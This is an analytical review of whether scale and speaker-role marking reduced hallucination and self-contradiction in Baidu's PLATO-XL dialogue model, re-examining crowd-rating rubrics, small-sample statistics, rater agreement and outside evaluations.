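# Hallucination and Self-Contradiction in Large Dialogue Models: The Evidence on Scale and Multi-Party Pre-Training

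## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu described PLATO-XL in September 2021. It is a dialogue model, meaning a language model trained mainly to produce the next reply in a conversation. Dialogue models of that period could make fluent small talk, but they had two well-known faults. They made plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucination, and they contradicted what they had written a few messages earlier, which researchers call inconsistency or self-contradiction. Bao, He and colleagues (2021), in *PLATO-XL*, reported that their 11-billion-parameter model showed both faults far less than earlier chatbots. They concluded that the two problems were "alleviated remarkably" and mainly credited "the implicit knowledge absorbed in the tremendous parameters" and a method called multi-party aware pre-training. The conference version,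 *PLATO-XL* (2022), came out fourteen months later.

That conclusion combines two causal claims that the paper's introduction makes separately. The first is that the model's size lets it absorb common knowledge, so it hallucinates less. The second is that multi-party training identifies for the model which user wrote which message, so it contradicts itself less. Either claim could be true without the other. Both could also be false even if the errors did fall, because a new model usually also differs from its predecessors in its data and length of training.

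### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose parameters are numbers adjusted during training. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The English version of PLATO-XL has a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. "Scale" below means only the number of parameters, though developers often increase the amount of training text and computation at the same time.

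Training usually has two stages, pre-training and then fine-tuning, and pre-training costs more. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a chatbot for civil rights archives, defines pre-training as training on large text collections from which a model learns general linguistic, factual and reasoning patterns. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific collection and changes some or all of the model's parameters. In retrieval, a search system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, without changing the parameters.

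For PLATO-XL, each pre-training example consists of a context c (the earlier messages) and a response r (the message that a real person wrote next). The model assigns the response a probability one token at a time:

p(r | c) = p(r₁ | c) × p(r₂ | c, r₁) × … × p(r_T | c, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over all examples. A token adds about 0.7 to the penalty if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula doesn't measure truth or consistency. If people usually write a false remark at some point in a conversation, predicting that remark lowers the penalty. Training can improve accuracy or consistency only indirectly, because knowing facts and keeping track of speakers help the model predict what people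 write.

### Chatbots made from comment threads

These models were trained mostly on public discussions from social media. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, describe how they prepared this data for Meena, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters. A discussion forms a tree, with the first message as the root and each reply branching from the message it answers. Any path down the tree can be read as a conversation, in which each message serves in turn as a response, with up to seven earlier messages as its context. The Meena team extracted 867 million of these pairs of context and response. At Microsoft, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, cut Reddit comment chains into 147 million root-to-leaf conversations. PLATO-XL's training sets held 811 million English examples from Reddit and 1.2 billion Chinese examples.

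Threads like these often have more than two participants. For example, Ana might post that she has just moved to Lisbon. Ben answers that he grew up there and hates the hills, Carla tells Ben that she loves them, and Ana thanks them both. The website shows a name beside each comment, but if the names are missing from the model's training text, "I" refers to three different people with nothing to mark which one the model must imitate. Bao and colleagues argue that models trained on such material tend to mix up the participants and then have difficulty giving consistent replies. To address this, they add a role embedding, a learned vector, to every token of a message to show who wrote it. Baidu's first PLATO model, from 2020, already had role embeddings but assigned them as if two people were taking turns.

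Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) dealt with the same mismatch at the fine-tuning stage. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, they pre-trained Facebook's Blender models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, which they noted were "group discussions, rather than direct two-way conversational data". They then fine-tuned the models on two-person conversations written by paid crowdworkers. In one collection, each worker played a character described in a few sentences, such as a video game designer whose son plays football. Fine-tuning can therefore give a chatbot practice at being one consistent person without multi-party marking in pre-training, which makes finished systems harder to compare.

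### Four kinds of error

In a hypothetical chat, Ruth, a nurse from Leeds, is discussing her upcoming trip to Sydney with a bot. She has pasted in her hotel's leaflet, which lists breakfast from seven to ten. The bot has been playing a retired teacher who has never left Scotland. Its next message reads: "Sydney is a fine capital city, and breakfast runs until eleven, so you can sleep in. I loved my own holiday there. It was such a rest from the night shifts on my ward in Leeds."

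The capital of Australia is Canberra, so the message opens with a factual error. The breakfast hours conflict with a supplied document. The holiday is a self-contradiction, since the teacher has never left Scotland. The ward in Leeds is part of Ruth's life, but the bot claims it as its own. Researchers call this mistaken identity, a special case of self-contradiction in which a bot takes over its partner's name, role or experiences. Conflict with a document and factual error can each occur without the other. If the hotel has changed its hours since printing the leaflet, a reply that copies the leaflet is factually wrong.

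Published definitions of hallucination differ, so two studies that both report a "hallucination rate" may have counted different things. Bao and colleagues define hallucination as plausible statements with factual errors, and they had human raters score it separately from inconsistency. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts hallucinations into a factuality type, which includes plausible claims that no real-world evidence can verify, and a faithfulness type, which covers departures from the material in the prompt. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) follows a taxonomy that also counts text that contradicts itself as a faithfulness hallucination, so Ruth's bot would be hallucinating about its holiday too. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) measured "groundedness", the extent to which a response contains claims that a reader can check against a known source.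 *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the lack of a common scheme a serious obstacle to benchmarking.

Even within *PLATO-XL*, the rating categories are broader than their names suggest. Raters mark a response down for hallucination if some details are factually incorrect or if it is so incoherent and empty that they treat it as invalid. They mark it down for inconsistency if it is illogical in itself or conflicts with the context, which includes the partner's messages as well as the speaker's own. A drop in either score may therefore reflect fewer of these other faults, not only fewer factual errors or self-contradictions.

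The distinction between facts and consistency also affects which remedy could work. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) defines a contradiction as a last message that conflicts with something earlier in the dialogue. In one of its examples, a bot calls itself a stay-at-home mother and then, asked how many children it has, replies that it has none yet. A model could know every fact about the world and still make this mistake, because the relevant information is earlier in the conversation. Labels that show who wrote what, meanwhile, contain no facts about the world, such as the capital of Australia. It therefore seems reasonable for Baidu to link scale to factual accuracy and the labels to consistency, although a larger model may also be better at using earlier messages.

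Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, fine-tuned a Blender model on dialogues from a fantasy role-playing game and asked people to mark each message in which the model confused itself with its partner. They found this error, mistaken identity, in about 6.5% of messages and 35% of conversations, compared with 1.3% of messages by human players. In one exchange, the model was playing a guest speaking to a thief and said it was the thief. The baseline model could read only the last 128 tokens, but extending the window to fit every conversation did not reduce the error (7.4% of messages). The model had the information about who it was and failed to use it, a failure that speaker marking might address.

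### Why the effect of size was in doubt

Bao and colleagues presented their work partly as an answer to two cases in which a larger dialogue model did worse than a smaller one. In their summary, DialoGPT did better at 345 million parameters than at 762 million, and Blender did better at 2.7 billion than at 9.4 billion. If dialogue models stopped improving with size, there would be little reason to build one with 11 billion parameters.

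The DialoGPT result is weaker than that summary suggests. The 345-million-parameter version led on most automatic scores when it used beam search, a procedure that tracks several candidate replies and picks the most probable. Without beam search, the larger version had the better BLEU score, which measures overlap with replies that people wrote. Human judges compared the two sizes on 2,000 test messages and split almost evenly on relevance (45% to 45%), informativeness (48% to 47%) and which reply seemed human (47% to 47%). The larger model was also trained for at most three passes through the data, and the smaller for up to five. These tests covered only single replies. When Adiwardana and colleagues tried both versions in longer conversations, the smaller one seemed "noticeably worse", so they used the larger.

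The Blender results are a firmer reason for doubt. Roller and colleagues trained the two larger Blender models on the same data for the same number of steps, and the 9.4-billion-parameter model was better at predicting unseen Reddit comments. Crowdworkers then chatted with each model, and judges compared those conversations with Meena's. Asked whom they would rather talk to at length, judges chose the 2.7-billion model over Meena 75% of the time and the 9.4-billion model 67% of the time. When judges compared the two Blender models directly, they chose the smaller one 56% of the time. Asked which speaker sounded more human, they rated the two about equally against Meena, at 65% and 66%. Size did help at the lower end of the range, since judges chose the 90-million-parameter Blender over Meena only 61% of the time on the first question.

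But none of these comparisons counted factual errors or contradictions, and people may enjoy a talkative bot that invents things. Roller and colleagues found it "relatively easy" to goad their models into factual errors, but such errors rarely came up in the crowdworkers' chats, which opened with "Hi!" and stayed on hobbies and pets. They also observed that the larger models contradicted themselves less often, but gave no counts. Nie and colleagues stressed that contradictions persisted even at 9.4 billion parameters. Both observations can be true, but the size of the effect remains unknown. The early results therefore cast doubt on the idea that bigger chatbots are more enjoyable to talk to, but provide little evidence about the errors that Baidu's claim concerns.

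### From dialogue models to general assistants

General language models soon replaced dedicated dialogue models as the basis for most dialogue systems. *An Overview on Language Models* (March 2023) describes most modern dialogue systems as fine-tuned general language models and gives the example of ChatGPT, built on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Google launched its assistant Bard on the dialogue model LaMDA and then announced a move to the larger general model PaLM, as AI Business reported in *Google to Boost Capabilities of its Bard Chatbot*. By 10 May 2023, Bard ran on PaLM's successor, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard gains a huge upgrade thanks to PaLM 2* (2023). Baidu built its assistant, ERNIE Bot, on both its general ERNIE models and its PLATO dialogue models, according to the company's announcement, carried by TMCnet (2023). Assistants now do more than converse. *Agentic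 Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that plan, retrieve information and call other software.

This history limits what we can infer about a current system from a 2021 result. An assistant that searches the web can correctly answer questions about things its parameters do not contain, so its error rate doesn't measure parametric knowledge (the facts a model can state from its trained weights) unless the testers turn search off. The case for speaker marking changes too. Bao and colleagues point out that general language models learn mostly from texts with a single author each, whereas the confusion they wanted to fix came from threads with many authors. The usual chat format of current assistants also already labels every turn as the user's or the assistant's, which is a simple form of speaker marking.

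### What would count as evidence

To show that scale reduced hallucination, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with the same data, number of training tokens, fine-tuning and method of choosing replies, then count the factual errors at each size. Such a comparison can easily go wrong. DialoGPT's largest version got fewer passes over the data, and the ranking on automatic scores changed with the search method. Even a well-controlled comparison would confound size with computation, because training computation grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so a larger model that reads the same text uses more of it.

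The error count must also account for evasion. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. A model can make fewer errors by making fewer factual statements, so a fall in errors supports the claim about absorbed knowledge only if the model still makes as many factual statements as before.

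The right experiment for speaker marking is an ablation, which removes or changes one component of a model and keeps the rest the same. One version would be trained with role embeddings and one without, and raters would count self-contradictions in each, ideally with mistaken identity as a separate category. A third version, with the alternating two-person labels of the original PLATO, would test whether multi-party labels work better than two-person ones. Bao and colleagues report neither kind of experiment. They trained one 11-billion-parameter model for each language, both with multi-party marking, and compared them with chatbots that differed in several ways at once. Running the ablation at two or more sizes would also test whether a large enough model can infer who is speaking from the text alone, so that the labels no longer make a difference.

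## Crowd ratings of finished chatbots

Baidu's evidence came from crowdworkers, who read conversations by PLATO-XL and rival chatbots and scored the replies for hallucination and inconsistency. PLATO-XL got the best score on both in every comparison. These comparisons could show that the errors fell, though not why, if the raters scored enough replies and PLATO-XL stated enough facts to get some wrong.

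### How Baidu trained and tested the model

Bao and colleagues built the English and Chinese versions to the same 72-layer design. In training, each version processed 150 billion tokens of social media conversation in batches of 2 million, or about 75,000 parameter updates. Each could take in up to 896 tokens of context and write a reply of up to 128 tokens. The training ran on 256 graphics processors. Facebook had fine-tuned Blender, but the team mentions no such fine-tuning before the small-talk tests. *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same team, confirms this for the Chinese version, which it describes as pre-trained on social media comments only.

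The main test was self-chat, in which one model plays both sides of a conversation. Each chat began with a set topic and ran for five rounds. Crowdworkers rated 50 chats per model, with three people rating each chat and the majority deciding the final score. The procedure came from *PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020), which tested Baidu's previous model on conversations of ten messages and had raters score only one speaker's messages. Raters gave each message 0, 1 or 2 for coherence and for informativeness. For PLATO-XL, the team added two yes-or-no scores, for inconsistency and hallucination, where a lower average is better.

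A second test used real conversations in Chinese. Baidu's own annotation staff talked with PLATO-XL and four commercial chatbots on 20 topics, such as travel, films and hobbies, for 7 to 14 rounds each. Two of the commercial chatbots were smart speakers, so the staff had to speak to them aloud. Crowdworkers then rated the transcripts in the same way.

### The scores

Every score in the two self-chat comparisons is a multiple of 0.004, or 1/250, as we would expect if raters scored five messages in each of 50 chats. On that assumption, a score of 0.024 means that 6 of the 250 messages had the fault. Bao and colleagues give only the averages, so we calculated the counts in brackets below.

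| English self-chat | Parameters | Hallucination | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.516 (129) | 0.508 (127) |
| PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.152 (38) | 0.068 (17) |
| Blender | 2.7 billion | 0.128 (32) | 0.084 (21) |
| PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.024 (6) | 0.024 (6) |

The Chinese comparison used a smaller PLATO-2 and three models from other groups.

| Chinese self-chat | Parameters | Hallucination | Inconsistency |
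|---|---|---|---|
| CDial-GPT | 95 million | 0.388 (97) | 0.104 (26) |
| PLATO-2 | 336 million | 0.056 (14) | 0.016 (4) |
| ProphetNet-X | 379 million | 0.296 (74) | 0.048 (12) |
| EVA | 2.8 billion | 0.356 (89) | 0.032 (8) |
| PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.016 (4) | 0.004 (1) |

In the conversations with people, PLATO-XL again came out well ahead. The sizes of the commercial systems are not public.

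| Chinese chats with people | Hallucination | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce (Microsoft) | 0.340 | 0.119 |
| Turing Robot | 0.287 | 0.048 |
| Tmall Genie | 0.301 | 0.052 |
| Xiao AI | 0.194 | 0.050 |
| PLATO-XL | 0.042 | 0.012 |

Twenty conversations of 7 to 14 rounds contain 140 to 280 chatbot replies. Only a total of 168 in that range matches PLATO-XL's published scores, so its inconsistency score of 0.012 probably represents 2 replies and its hallucination score of 0.042 probably represents 7.

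### How much of this could be chance

When the counts are this small, a few replies more or less can change the picture. A 95% interval gives the range of true error rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. Bao and colleagues report no intervals, so the ones here are again our calculation, using Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method when errors are rare:

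(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of faulty replies, n is the number of replies and z is 1.96. For PLATO-XL's English inconsistency score, p = 0.024 and n = 250, which gives an interval of (0.0317 ± 0.0205) / 1.0154, or 1.1% to 5.1%. PLATO-2 had 17 faulty replies, and its interval of 4.3% to 10.6% slightly overlaps PLATO-XL's. If the two models had the same true rate, a split of their 23 faulty replies at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would occur about 3 times in 100. Blender's interval, 5.6% to 12.5%, is entirely above PLATO-XL's.

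The hallucination gap in English is much wider. PLATO-XL's interval is again 1.1% to 5.1%, while PLATO-2's is 11.3% to 20.2% and Blender's is 9.2% to 17.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The formula wrongly treats the 250 replies as independent. A chat that goes wrong in its second round may stay wrong, and replies on the same topic are more alike than replies on different ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per chat and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Nobody has published ρ for these chats. If it were 0.25, the divisor would be 2, and the 250 replies would carry as much information as 125 independent ones. The English inconsistency intervals would then widen to 0.8–6.8% for PLATO-XL and 3.6–12.6% for PLATO-2, and would overlap substantially. The hallucination intervals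 would still not overlap, since PLATO-2's would start at about 10%.

The Chinese inconsistency ratings do not distinguish PLATO-XL from PLATO-2. Raters found 1 inconsistent reply from PLATO-XL and 4 from PLATO-2. If both models were equally prone to contradict themselves, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37.5% of the time. The intervals for the two rates (0.1–2.2% and 0.6–4.0%) also overlap substantially. An effect of size or multi-party training should be easiest to see in this comparison, because PLATO-2 had about one thirtieth of the parameters and used the older two-person labels. However, both models made so few errors in these short chats that the test had little room to show a difference.

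Such faults seem to be rare in longer conversations when nobody provokes them. *CDConv* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO, and found roughly one contradiction in every 30 turns. At that rate, 250 replies would contain about 8 contradictions, and halving the true rate would remove only about 4. About 18% of the contradictions were role confusion, in which the chatbot answers as if it were the user. Speaker marking should affect this fault most directly, but Baidu's inconsistency score does not count it separately. If PLATO-2's 17 inconsistent English replies divided in the same way, only about 3 would be role confusion.

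Zheng and colleagues found that chatbots were more likely to contradict themselves after certain kinds of user message, and they wrote a program to produce such messages. When the simulated user sent only a short filler such as "Emm", a 1.6-billion-parameter version of PLATO confused the roles in 27% of its next replies. In a self-chat, the other speaker is the same fluent model, not a program designed to provoke contradictions. A chatbot can therefore show low inconsistency in self-chat but still often confuse the roles when a real user gives short or awkward replies.

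### What raters marked as hallucination

Because invalid replies count as hallucinations, every irrelevant reply does too. An irrelevant reply gets 0 for coherence, which automatically sets its informativeness to 0, and those two zeros make it a hallucination. An obvious contradiction also gets 0 for coherence, so it can raise both the hallucination and contradiction scores, which Baidu reports as separate problems.

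DialoGPT's published average coherence was 0.792 out of 2, so its 250 replies lost 302 of a possible 500 points. Even if every reply lost at least one point, at least 52 must have lost both. Under the guide, at least 52 of DialoGPT's 129 hallucinations were therefore simply incoherent replies.

EVA is a more extreme case, with replies that lost 201 points for coherence. Under the guide, raters give the middle score only for minor conflicts, but they found a conflict of any kind in only 8 of EVA's replies, so nearly all the lost points must come from replies that scored 0. That implies about 97 incoherent replies, more than the 89 that raters marked as hallucinations. The raters evidently did not apply every rule strictly, and some may have given the middle score to replies that were only loosely relevant. Still, irrelevance alone could account for EVA's entire hallucination score. The same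 calculation gives about 14 incoherent replies for the Chinese PLATO-2, which had 14 hallucinations, and about 6 for PLATO-XL, which had 4.

In Chinese, then, the hallucination column may mostly be a second measure of whether the chatbot stayed on the subject. This explanation fits the English scores less well. PLATO-2 lost 67 points for informativeness, but it would have lost 76 if all 38 of its hallucinations had been invalid replies. If the raters kept to the guide, at least 9 of the 38 must have been factual errors, compared with at most 6 for PLATO-XL. That still suggests that the larger model made fewer factual errors, but by a much smaller margin than 38 to 6.

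### What differed besides size

More parameters did not always mean fewer hallucinations in the Chinese results. EVA had eight times as many parameters as the Chinese PLATO-2 but hallucinated more, scoring 0.356 against PLATO-2's 0.056.

Training data is a likely cause. *EVA* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2021) trained its model on 1.4 billion pairs of context and response, slightly more than PLATO-2's 1.2 billion. But the conversations averaged only 2.1 messages, so most consisted of one message and one answer. In *EVA2.0* (Gu, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a largely overlapping group at Tsinghua University examined the same data more closely and found "severe problems" with the relevance of replies to their contexts, the fluency of the language and the range of topics. They filtered the collection from 181 gigabytes down to 60, including some added sources, and trained new models on the result.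 The smallest, with 300 million parameters, did about as well as the original 2.8-billion-parameter EVA on automatic scores, which measure overlap with human replies and variety of wording. These scores are a poor measure of factual accuracy, but they show that better data, along with some changes in method, could make up for a ninefold difference in size on the quality that seems to have driven EVA's hallucination score.

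PLATO-XL also differed from the English PLATO-2 in much more than its number of parameters. PLATO-2 was trained on 684 million examples and PLATO-XL on 811 million. PLATO-2's context limit was 128 tokens, a seventh of PLATO-XL's, so by the end of a ten-message chat the opening may no longer have fit. PLATO-2 generated up to 20 candidate replies, each under a different setting of a hidden variable meant to capture the kind of response, and a second model picked the most coherent. Its developers had also fine-tuned it on conversations between crowdworkers. PLATO-XL had none of these extra stages. Some of these differences should have helped PLATO-XL and others may have helped PLATO-2, but the ratings show only their combined effect, together with that of size.

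Bao and colleagues tested the popular 2.7-billion-parameter version of Blender but not the largest version, which would have been the most informative comparison because it was nearly as big as PLATO-XL. If the largest Blender had still made many more errors than PLATO-XL, something other than size would have had to be the cause. If it had made about as few, the case for size would have been stronger and the case for multi-party training weaker.

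The paper offers sample dialogues but no comparison with a smaller PLATO-XL or one without speaker marking. In one sample, the first speaker is a slightly impatient expert and the second is a curious learner who keeps asking questions. Bao and colleagues credit multi-party training with keeping the two characters distinct. They also cite discussions of nuclear energy and the Mariana Trench as a sign of how much knowledge the model's parameters hold. The captions label these samples "cherry-picked". They show what the model could do at its best, but an 11-billion-parameter model without speaker marking might have produced equally good ones.

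Later work by the same team raised a chatbot's ratings without changing its size. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Chinese PLATO-XL on 5,838 new conversations, for which annotators had selected, revised or replaced replies that the model suggested. In self-chats, average coherence rose from 1.788 to 1.912 and informativeness from 1.624 to 1.820. Informativeness reached 1.920 when the researchers also trained the model to rank replies by human preference. In the 2021 ratings, the gap between the 336-million-parameter PLATO-2 and PLATO-XL had been 0.076 on each scale. Scores from the two studies are not strictly comparable (PLATO-XL's informativeness had been 1.948 in 2021), but the gains within the later study came from the same rating task and the same base model. A few thousand suitable conversations can evidently change a chatbot's scores by as much as a large difference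 in parameters.

### How many facts PLATO-XL stated

A hallucination score of 0.016 would mean 98.4% accuracy only if every reply contained a fact that could be wrong, and most small talk does not. For example, "I like dancing" can fit the conversation and tell the listener something, but a rater cannot look it up.

Baidu's team changed its scoring in 2022. *PLATO-K* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2022) compared a new Chinese model with PLATO-XL and others in self-chats of five rounds, using 50 everyday topics and 50 that called for factual knowledge. Raters first judged whether each message contained factual information that an outside source could confirm, and the share of messages that did was the "knowledgeability" score. Raters then checked outside sources to see whether the information was right, and the share of messages with correct facts was the "groundedness" score. A message without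 checkable facts scored 0 on both.

On everyday topics, PLATO-XL scored 0.004 for knowledgeability. Only 1 in 250 of its messages contained a checkable fact, and that one was correct. A model that states so few facts has few chances to hallucinate, regardless of what knowledge its parameters contain.

On the knowledge-heavy topics, PLATO-XL scored 0.108 for knowledgeability and 0.068 for groundedness. This means that 27 of its 250 messages (10.8%) contained checkable facts, and 17 (6.8%) contained facts that were correct. The other 10 had an error, which is only 4% of all its messages but more than a third of those with checkable facts. The table applies the same calculation, which is ours, to every model in the study. PLATO-K (I) is the new model before its makers taught it to use a search engine.

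| Knowledge-heavy topics | Knowledgeability | Groundedness | Factual messages with an error | Errors as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDial-GPT | 0.004 | 0.000 | 1 of 1 | 0.4% |
| EVA2.0 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 2.0% |
| PLATO-XL | 0.108 | 0.068 | 10 of 27 (37%) | 4.0% |
| PLATO-K (I) | 0.428 | 0.336 | 23 of 107 (21%) | 9.2% |
| PLATO-K | 0.528 | 0.444 | 21 of 132 (16%) | 8.4% |

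The last two columns rank the models in nearly opposite ways, because they answer different questions. The share of all messages with an error is the product of two quantities:

errors per message = (share of messages that state facts) × (share of those that are wrong)

PLATO-XL makes 0.108 × 0.37 = 0.04 errors per message, and PLATO-K makes 0.528 × 0.16 = 0.084. By this measure, which is the closest to what the 2021 hallucination score measured, PLATO-XL looks twice as reliable as its successor, and the best model would be CDial-GPT, a small chatbot that stated one fact in 250 messages and got it wrong. But PLATO-K is more than twice as reliable as PLATO-XL when judged by the share of factual messages that are wrong (16% compared with 37%). People need this second measure to decide whether to believe a chatbot or to assess how much knowledge its parameters hold.

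These counts are small too. PLATO-XL made 10 errors in 27 factual statements (95% interval 22% to 56%), and EVA2.0 made 5 in 15 (15% to 58%). PLATO-XL had four times as many parameters, but the ratings give no evidence that its factual statements were more often correct. It did make more of them, including more correct ones (17 to EVA2.0's 10), so the larger model may have been more likely to state facts but no more accurate when it did.

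This doesn't prove that PLATO-XL's low hallucination score in 2021 came from the same reticence. The topics were different, and nobody has rated the English version in this way. PLATO-XL averaged 1.948 out of 2 for informativeness in the Chinese self-chats of 2021, but that doesn't show that it stated many facts, because the rating guide gave full marks for "appropriate and correct information", and personal remarks could qualify. The guide also didn't tell raters to check outside sources, so they could miss a plausible error unless they already knew the facts. Without a count of factual statements, the 2021 scores don't show whether the model was more accurate or just made fewer factual claims.

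### What changed in PLATO-K

PLATO-K's replies contain far more factual claims than PLATO-XL's, and a larger share of them are correct, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. PLATO-K has up to 22 billion parameters, twice as many as PLATO-XL, and it processed 200 billion tokens in pre-training instead of 150 billion. It also encodes word positions differently. Half of its pre-training text came from social media and half from news, books, encyclopedias and other web pages, which the team split into a kind of one-person dialogue. The team then fine-tuned the model on about 16,000 conversations between people, and in a second stage trained it to write search queries and use the results.

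Search is the only stage whose effect was measured separately. Before it was added, PLATO-K stated facts in 107 of 250 messages on knowledge-heavy topics, and 23 of those 107 contained errors. Afterwards it stated facts in 132 messages, and 21 of those contained errors. Search let the model state facts more often without adding errors, but the samples are too small to distinguish the error rates of 21% and 16%. The much larger increase, from 27 factual messages for PLATO-XL to 107 for PLATO-K, came before search was added. It must come from some mixture of encyclopedic text, human conversations, more parameters and longer training.

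In the PLATO-K study, Bao and colleagues mainly credit the knowledge that the model memorized in its first stage and the information it looked up in its second, which differs in emphasis from the 2021 conclusion. In a footnote, they write that doubling the parameters, adding tokens and using a new position method "also bring minor improvements". They base this on earlier research and preliminary experiments whose results they do not give. If they are right, the model's training text and the information it looked up mattered more for its factual accuracy than doubling its size, at least in this range. Social media comments contain few facts to memorize, and extra parameters cannot store facts that the training text lacks.

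### Ratings from outside Baidu

The PLATO-XL scores cited so far all come from its own developers. In *ChatPLUG*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Alibaba compared it with their own chatbot, which they had an interest in showing to be better. They had each system chat with itself from 50 prompts, and crowdworkers rated the conversations. PLATO-XL got the worst hallucination score of the six systems, at 0.20. EVA2.0 scored 0.04, as did ChatGLM, a general Chinese model with 6 billion parameters that its makers had fine-tuned with human feedback. On persona consistency, where higher is better, PLATO-XL came last with 0.72, and the other five scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

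These scores are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that raters gave one verdict per conversation rather than per reply. PLATO-XL would then have hallucinated in 10 of 50 conversations and slipped out of character in 14. In Baidu's own Chinese self-chats, raters marked 4 replies as hallucinations, so at most 4 of 50 conversations were affected. The two studies used different prompts, raters and perhaps settings for generating replies, so they do not measure quite the same thing. But the outside result does not support the idea that PLATO-XL was unusually factual or consistent.

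A second test by Tian and colleagues is also consistent with PLATO-XL avoiding facts. They collected 500 conversation openings from users and had raters score each system's next reply. PLATO-XL's replies averaged about 10 tokens and were rated the least informative of all the models tested, at 0.574 out of 1. On open factual questions, raters found inaccurate information in 9.8% of its replies, compared with 5.7% for ChatGLM, even though ChatGLM's replies averaged 157 tokens and so had far more room for mistakes. In *PANGU-BOT*, Mi, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2022) asked Baidu's PLATO simple general-knowledge questions through its public WeChat account. Crowdworkers judged 23.8% of the answers correct.

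## How well human ratings and automatic detectors measure these errors

Baidu's and Alibaba's raters judged PLATO-XL very differently. The two teams asked different questions, but raters often disagree even when they answer the same question.

### How often raters agree

Baidu's self-chat scores follow the majority of three raters, so they don't reveal how often the three agreed. Researchers usually report this as Fleiss' kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

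κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that gave a reply the same score. Pₑ is the share that would match if raters assigned scores at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance.

The correction for chance matters most when faults are rare. PLATO-XL's English hallucination score of 0.024 represents 6 of 250 replies. If all three raters flagged the same 6 replies and no others, kappa would be 1. Suppose instead that only two raters flagged each of those 6, and only one rater flagged each of 12 others. The majority vote still gives 6, but 24 of the 750 individual ratings are now flags, so Pₑ is 0.968² + 0.032², or 0.938. The raters agree in 95.2% of pairs, yet kappa is only 0.23, because nearly all the agreement concerns replies that nobody flagged.

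Bao and colleagues report no kappa for PLATO-XL, so its scores could come from either situation. For PLATO-K they report a kappa of 0.653, which is "substantial" by a common rule of thumb. But kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if three raters all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will agree perfectly and miss the error in a response that says so.

Human raters agree only moderately on whether a chatbot has contradicted itself, even though all the evidence is in the conversation. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, asked three crowdworkers whether a chatbot's reply contradicted one of its earlier messages. The workers had passed a screening test, but their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.41 and 0.47. Many of the replies were ambiguous. In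 one chat, a speaker says they had a promising interview that day. PLATO-2 continues as that speaker and explains that it went well because the company called back to set up an interview. A reader could see no contradiction here by assuming that the company called to arrange a second interview.

Contradictions that people write on purpose are clearer than those that models produce. When one worker flagged a reply as contradictory, both of the others agreed 78% of the time if a person had written the contradiction for a dataset, but only 30% of the time if a model had written the reply. A majority vote can therefore discard many replies that a real user might find contradictory.

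### One chatbot with three hallucination scores

Huawei also ran two tests of EVA, the 2.8-billion-parameter Chinese chatbot that did badly in Baidu's comparison, and got a different hallucination score each time.

| Test of EVA | Who rated | What counted as hallucination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, self-chat | Three crowdworkers reading transcripts | Factual errors and invalid replies | 0.356 |
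| Huawei, self-chat | Three annotators reading transcripts | Factual errors and conflicts with common sense | 0.147 |
| Huawei, live chat | The person chatting | Factual errors and conflicts with common sense | 0.057 |

Different definitions of hallucination could account for the whole difference between the first two scores. Baidu's rubric counts irrelevant replies as hallucinations, whereas Mi and colleagues scored coherence separately, and 47% of EVA's self-chat replies failed on it. Under Baidu's rubric, those replies would also have counted as hallucinations, and EVA would have scored at least 0.47.

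Different definitions cannot explain the drop from 0.147 to 0.057, because both Huawei tests used the same rubric. All five chatbots in the study scored 37% to 68% lower in live chat. The topics had changed slightly, with hobbies and music replacing geography. The raters had also changed. Outsiders rated the self-chats from transcripts, while participants in the live chats scored each reply as it arrived. A person can also steer the conversation away from a false remark, while a model talking to itself may build on it.

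Even the ranking of EVA and the much smaller CDial-GPT depended on the type of chat. EVA hallucinated more in Huawei's self-chats (0.147 versus 0.108) but slightly less in live chats (0.057 versus 0.068). These scores don't measure how much EVA knew. When the same researchers asked it simple general-knowledge questions, crowdworkers judged 3.6% of its answers correct.

### Labels for single faults

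Asking about one narrowly defined fault at a time can reduce such confusion. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) developed ABC-Eval, in which annotators answer yes or no for each reply in a chat. Its 16 labels include "fact contradiction" (the reply gets encyclopedic or expert knowledge wrong), "self contradiction" and "partner contradiction" (the bot contradicts or misremembers something the user said).

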